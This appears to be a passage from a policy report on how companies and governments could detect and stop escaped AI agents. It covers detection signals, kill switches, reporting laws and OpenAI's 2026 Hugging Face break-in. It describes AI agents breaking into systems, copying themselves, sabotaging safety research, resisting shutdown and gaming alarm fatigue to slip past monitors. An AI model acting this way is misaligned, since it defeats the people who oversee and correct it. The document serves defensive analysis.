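| Unexpected connections or copies across infrastructure | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High | Remains if copies contact one another |
| Conversations in which people report manipulative or disobedient AI | High | High | Remains if it deals with people |
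| Leaked keys and odd activity in public code collections | High | Medium | Remains if it uses those sites |
| Habits in the choice of web domains, language and cloud providers | Medium | Medium | Partly remains |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate | May disappear on slow hardware |

Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to AI providers the most reliable structural sign currently available, because a few cloud companies do most of the computing for advanced models. Monitoring this traffic is a good way to catch an agent that uses stolen accounts, but it wouldn't catch one running its own weights on hijacked servers, which is the case that matters most here. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less as systems move from the cloud to local hardware.

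Old address records and website security certificate logs, both public, can also show that many new servers share an unusual setup. An investigator who found one copy could search these records for others like it. The method would miss copies that never offered a service to the internet and would work badly if each copy had a different setup, as Palisade's did.

Agents' behavior can also provide clues, and the experts recommended looking for agents that do far more than a task requires or that pursue a trivial goal with the sophistication expected of a government. OpenAI's agents fit that description in July 2026, when they carried out a major break-in to improve a test score. But such behavior shows only that something unusual is happening. An investigator would still have to establish that an AI was responsible, which model it was, and where its weights were running.

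Bollinger and colleagues say that public evidence alone isn't enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Cloud providers and AI companies hold much of the most useful evidence, such as internal records of who is using which model. The researchers recommend agreements to share that information with independent monitors. Nobody has tested their scheme on an escaped system, so the ratings in the table are expert opinions, not measured rates of detection.

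### When a late detection still helps

Detecting a system after it has spread is most useful while its copies depend on something defenders can take away. If defenders learn from a captured copy that all the others get in through the same flaw, repairing that flaw protects even machines they have never examined. They can lower the success rate of each attempt to get in without knowing where most of the copies are, and lowering it from 33% to 6% would give them about 17 hours to remove the average copy instead of three.

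How much an earlier alarm helps depends on how fast the system spreads. If the number of copies doubles every five days, an alarm that comes ten days earlier leaves defenders with a quarter as many copies to find. A weak model on television boxes would probably spread about that slowly. For such a system, spreading is not a point of no return, because people could keep the number of copies low, even if they might never remove them all, and the system would have little computing power to attempt a takeover with.

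The situation is much worse if a capable model can spread through data centers. Suppose each copy tries to copy itself to another machine once an hour, and a third of the attempts succeed, as they did for Qwen3.6-27B against Palisade's easy targets. One copy would become about a thousand within a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. By then, the system would probably have infected most of the machines it could reach, so detection would do little to limit its growth.

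Defenders could still disconnect whole data centers, and the shortage of suitable hardware would still limit the number of copies. But some uses of an escaped model don't require millions of copies. Ladish worried that a few thousand unmonitored copies might work out how to break back into an AI company. If so, removing 92% of 100,000 copies might not be enough, because 8,000 would remain.

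## Whether people act on a detection in time

Two companies could receive the same alarm about the same AI agent at the same time, but only one might still be able to stop it, because a company that needs a day to respond loses control earlier in a takeover attempt than one that needs an hour. A company that is unwilling to respond has lost control from the start, even if its off switch works.

### Where the time goes

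After an alarm, someone has to verify that it is real, attribute the activity to a particular system, decide what to do, and do it. The known incidents involving AI agents include delays at all four steps.

Verification was slow at Alibaba, where researchers connected the mining to their own agent only after the alarms had recurred over several training runs.

Hugging Face had noticed the break-in by July 13, but it didn't learn whose agents were responsible until July 20, when OpenAI contacted it about stolen credentials.

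The weak point at OpenAI was the decision about whether to act. On June 27, its on-call staff understood roughly what the agents were doing and still advised letting the test run. OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on August 26, which differ slightly in their judgment of such moments. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," while the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could."

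Acting on the detection also took days. OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the July 19 alarm and blocked the ExploitGym test company-wide the next day. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control may happen faster than people can make decisions. He thinks a response should still work when detection and verification work poorly. This requires defenders to have some measures they are willing to use on weak evidence.

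### A National Security Council with the wrong suspect

Governments may find attribution even harder than companies do, because they have more suspects. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Players took the roles of the senior officials on the US National Security Council who advise the president in a crisis. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players. Current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organizations filled the rest.

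In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

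What the players wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspect | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

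The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so players wanted to identify the attacker before they committed themselves. If the president had wrongly blamed China and sent ships toward Taiwan in the first week, China might have refused to cooperate in the second.

Players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures save time because a government can take them before it knows who is responsible. If verifying takes one hour, attributing a day, deciding three hours and acting two, a government that does these in order needs 30 hours, while one that isolates the suspect data centers while still looking for the culprit needs six.

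Players rated the government's ability to shut down robots, vehicles and similar systems as poor. It would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of them foreign, and the off switches might have to be physically built into the machines. Players also worried about the economic and social side effects, and asked for estimates that nobody had. Yet uncertainty about further attacks pushed them toward more aggressive measures. In two of the runs, they argued over whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines, which might help or might wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

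The exercise is better evidence of what officials would argue about than of how long they would take. Under the script, players learned who the culprit was after a week whatever they did, and by then the agents had spread so far that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. A real council would have far more staff and information, but it might also face an AI that planted evidence against China.

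*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France rehearsed a related crisis. In the scenario, criminals exploit a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so there are human culprits to find.

### The off switches that exist

The September 2026 Axios article *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that there is no single switch for shutting down AI. Companies can turn off individual servers, but an advanced system runs on many, so they are building mechanisms that each remove something an agent needs.

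| Mechanism | What it can stop | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alerts | A test or a training run | Staff who answer the alert and pause the activity |
| Anthropic's monitoring | A risky action, which it can flag or delay | A monitor that recognizes the action |
| Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft | One request, session or agent, or a customer's whole account | The agent's need for credentials that the product can block |
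| Chips that need a license to run (proposed) | Any computing on an unlicensed chip | Manufacturers building the mechanism into all advanced chips |

Anthropic's test of its monitoring shows how much the second mechanism can miss. According to Axios, the company ran 40 simulated attacks past the monitor ten times each. The monitor caught eight of them every time and never caught 20. If it had a 50% chance of catching each attack on each trial, only about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten trials. Most of the misses were therefore attacks that the monitor consistently failed to detect, so running it again would not have helped.

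MuleSoft says its kill order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of agents that work through a customer's accounts, but a model running its own weights on hijacked servers doesn't need those accounts.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, proposed licensed chips in 2024. The unusual advantage of these chips is that they stop working when their license expires, without anyone having to decide to shut them off. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need stronger protection against sophisticated attacks, and countries would have to agree to put the technology in every advanced chip. An escaped AI could also look for older chips without it.

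Governments have thought about such tools mainly as ways to halt AI development. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists 35 measures and rates how ready the technology for each was in 2025. It rates 15 high, 12 medium and eight low.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| High: no technical obstacle | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centers; monitoring or restricting activity at data centers |
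| Medium: needs significant work | Moving AI chips into a few registered data centers; securing model weights |
| Low: no working prototype, or important parts undefined | Chips that report their own location; limits built into chips; monitoring consumer computers |

Most of the measures that could work today apply to large data centers in known locations. The measures a government would need against an AI on hidden or household hardware are largely not ready. A high rating also does not show that any government has put the measure in place, and inspectors will not quickly close a data center they have never visited.

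The paper treats emergency shutdown separately and doesn't rate it. It suggests that cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms check their customers' identities. These checks would slow an escaped AI's growth even before anyone declared an emergency, which would give a slow government more time to act.

### Deadlines for reporting

Several laws and codes now require AI companies to tell the authorities about serious incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

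| Rules | Type of incident | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
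| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm, for example to health or property | 15 days |

These periods begin when the company learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long it can take to notice one. They are also long compared with the attempts. OpenAI's agents had administrator-level rights in one computing cluster and a privileged foothold in another less than 13 hours after their first command on Hugging Face's systems. In Palisade's experiment, a model made a working copy of itself about every 54 minutes, a rate that allows more than 130 copies, one after another, in five days.

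The rules in the table set deadlines for reporting an incident to a government, not for responding to it. A company could stop an agent within minutes and report the incident two weeks later, or report it at once and leave the agent running. Receiving a report also doesn't give the government a way to shut anything down.

Rules also differ in which incidents they cover. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, so a copy that escaped and sat idle would not meet that test. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU code fits a quiet escape much better because it names self-exfiltration directly.

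Early reports can still shorten the response, mostly by helping with attribution. In July, Hugging Face chose to disclose the break-in, and it and OpenAI then established the connection by comparing stolen credentials. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail about the attack either.

### Would a company stop its best model?

The most pessimistic view is that companies would have the time and tools to respond but would choose not to. Buck Shlegeris argued that this was a real possibility in his August 2024 post *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He imagined a company whose AIs do most of its research. While working on an ordinary task, one copy tries to hack the data center and get unmonitored access to its own weights, but the company's safeguards stop it.

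Shlegeris would want the company to stop using the model, but he expected many of his colleagues to disagree. They would say that it had happened only once, that models do odd things, and that this one may have been imitating stories about AI takeovers. Competitors would be only months behind. If he is right, the advantage of having to catch an AI only once largely disappears, because catching it persuades few people who were not already worried.

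*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published in April 2025, describes a harder choice based on weaker evidence. A fictional company, OpenBrain, relies on a model called Agent-4 for its research and cybersecurity. An older model finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when random noise is added to its workings, as if it had been devoting some of its ability to sabotaging the work. Probes that read its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. But the probes are known for false alarms, and each oddity has an innocent explanation.

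In the AI 2027 scenario, the safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to the older model. Company leaders are interested, but a Chinese competitor is two months behind. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed while giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring it more closely. Officials had already agreed to build an emergency system to shut down any data center where they detected something suspicious, but they respond to this detection by holding meetings.

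In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running at first, but cuts the shared memory that half a million copies use to coordinate. It then isolates older versions of the model and asks them all the same questions. Their answers contradict one another, and the lies give OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The safer replacement speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead. In the other ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and its successors eventually take over.

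The slowdown ending offers the useful idea that defenders can act on weak evidence in ways that produce stronger evidence, but it assumes that Agent-4 accepts the delay. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* later called it plausible that such a system would not "go down without a fight." A committee that restricts a capable AI and then deliberates for weeks alerts the AI while it can still resist.

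### What changed after July 2026

Since July 2026 there has been a real case to compare these stories with. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause lasted two weeks. In late August OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and the company acknowledged significant costs and delays. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI delayed its next major model, Astra. The managers in Shlegeris's story would probably have done less than OpenAI did.

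OpenAI also changed how it monitors models and responds to alarms. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. Before July, monitoring covered much of the company's internal coding work but not the tests in which the attack began. Alerts are meant to reach staff within 30 minutes of the suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. New procedures are to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

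The rule's most important feature is probably that it reverses the burden of proof. If it had applied to the alarm at 12:03 on July 19, staff would have had to pause the tests by 12:33. The agents had read the 956 secrets by 14:43, so the pause could have prevented them from reading many of those secrets.

It is less clear that the rule would have helped on June 27. The staff on call that day knew the alarm was real and that agents were misusing Artifactory, but they did not consider the misuse serious. A rule based on whether an alarm is false works only if staff do not start treating real alarms as false because they seem unimportant.

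An hour is also too long for some attempts, since a one-terabyte file can be copied out in 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if nobody answers the alert, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases. The monitors also depend on the model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reveal a model's real goals, according to research cited by Fortune, some of it from Anthropic. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company trains its models in ways meant to minimize this risk.

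Critics found OpenAI less willing to apply its own rules. The highest danger level in the company's safety policy, "critical," calls for stronger safeguards. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) in July that on a plain reading of the policy, the models behind the attack had reached that level. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this and promised a report after its review. In August it rated Astra critical for cybersecurity, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #181*, the model was still on track for a wide release.

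The evidence on whether people are willing to act on a detection is mixed, and it is weaker than it looks on both sides. OpenAI locked away the research model, but few of its staff had ever used it, so giving it up was a small sacrifice. The training pause was a larger sacrifice and is stronger evidence of willingness, but OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked another company and the attack had become public. The three earlier alarms were known only inside OpenAI, and none led to a comparable pause. A takeover attempt that harmed no outsider until late would also produce alarms known only inside the company.

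Outside pressure did grow. On July 28, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that some companies may be close to automating AI research completely, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Members of Congress also questioned companies about the break-ins. Managers find it harder to ignore an alarm when employees know about it and are willing to object publicly.

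### The price of a false alarm

People who hesitate to act on an alarm are often right to doubt it, since most alarms are false, but an alarm that is probably false can still justify action. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a company's best model is scheming, and that a probe flags 90% of schemers and 5% of innocent models. If the probe flags the model, the chance that it is scheming rises to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%. An executive who said the warning was probably false would be correct, but a 27% chance that the company's most capable model is working against it is surely enough to justify cutting the model's permissions for a few days.

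Frequent small pauses add up too. If a company receives 200 severe alerts a month and its staff can dismiss 95% of them within half an hour, the other ten still lead to a pause. If each pause halts the main training run for six hours, the company loses 60 hours a month, about 8% of its time. Over a year that is 30 days, half of the lead that OpenBrain was afraid of losing. Managers would have a strong reason to make the monitors less sensitive, and each competitor that didn't have to pause would add to the pressure.

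The size of the response therefore has to depend on how easily people can undo it. A paused test can resume the same afternoon with little lost. Withdrawing a model that millions of customers use would be much more expensive, and a government that cut the power to a region because of a false alarm could kill people. Gruetzemacher thinks companies could install automatic circuit breakers now with little political difficulty. He proposes them only for accidents, but inside a company's own data center they seem worth using against a hostile AI too, because a pause gives people time to find out which of the two they are facing.

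An AI that understood the rule could set off harmless alarms until tired staff dismissed them out of habit or raised the threshold. Burglars do the same when they trip an alarm night after night before breaking in. A company could make this harder by having a second team re-examine a sample of the alarms the first team dismissed. At OpenAI, such a team might have re-examined the June 27 alarm in the two weeks before the attack.
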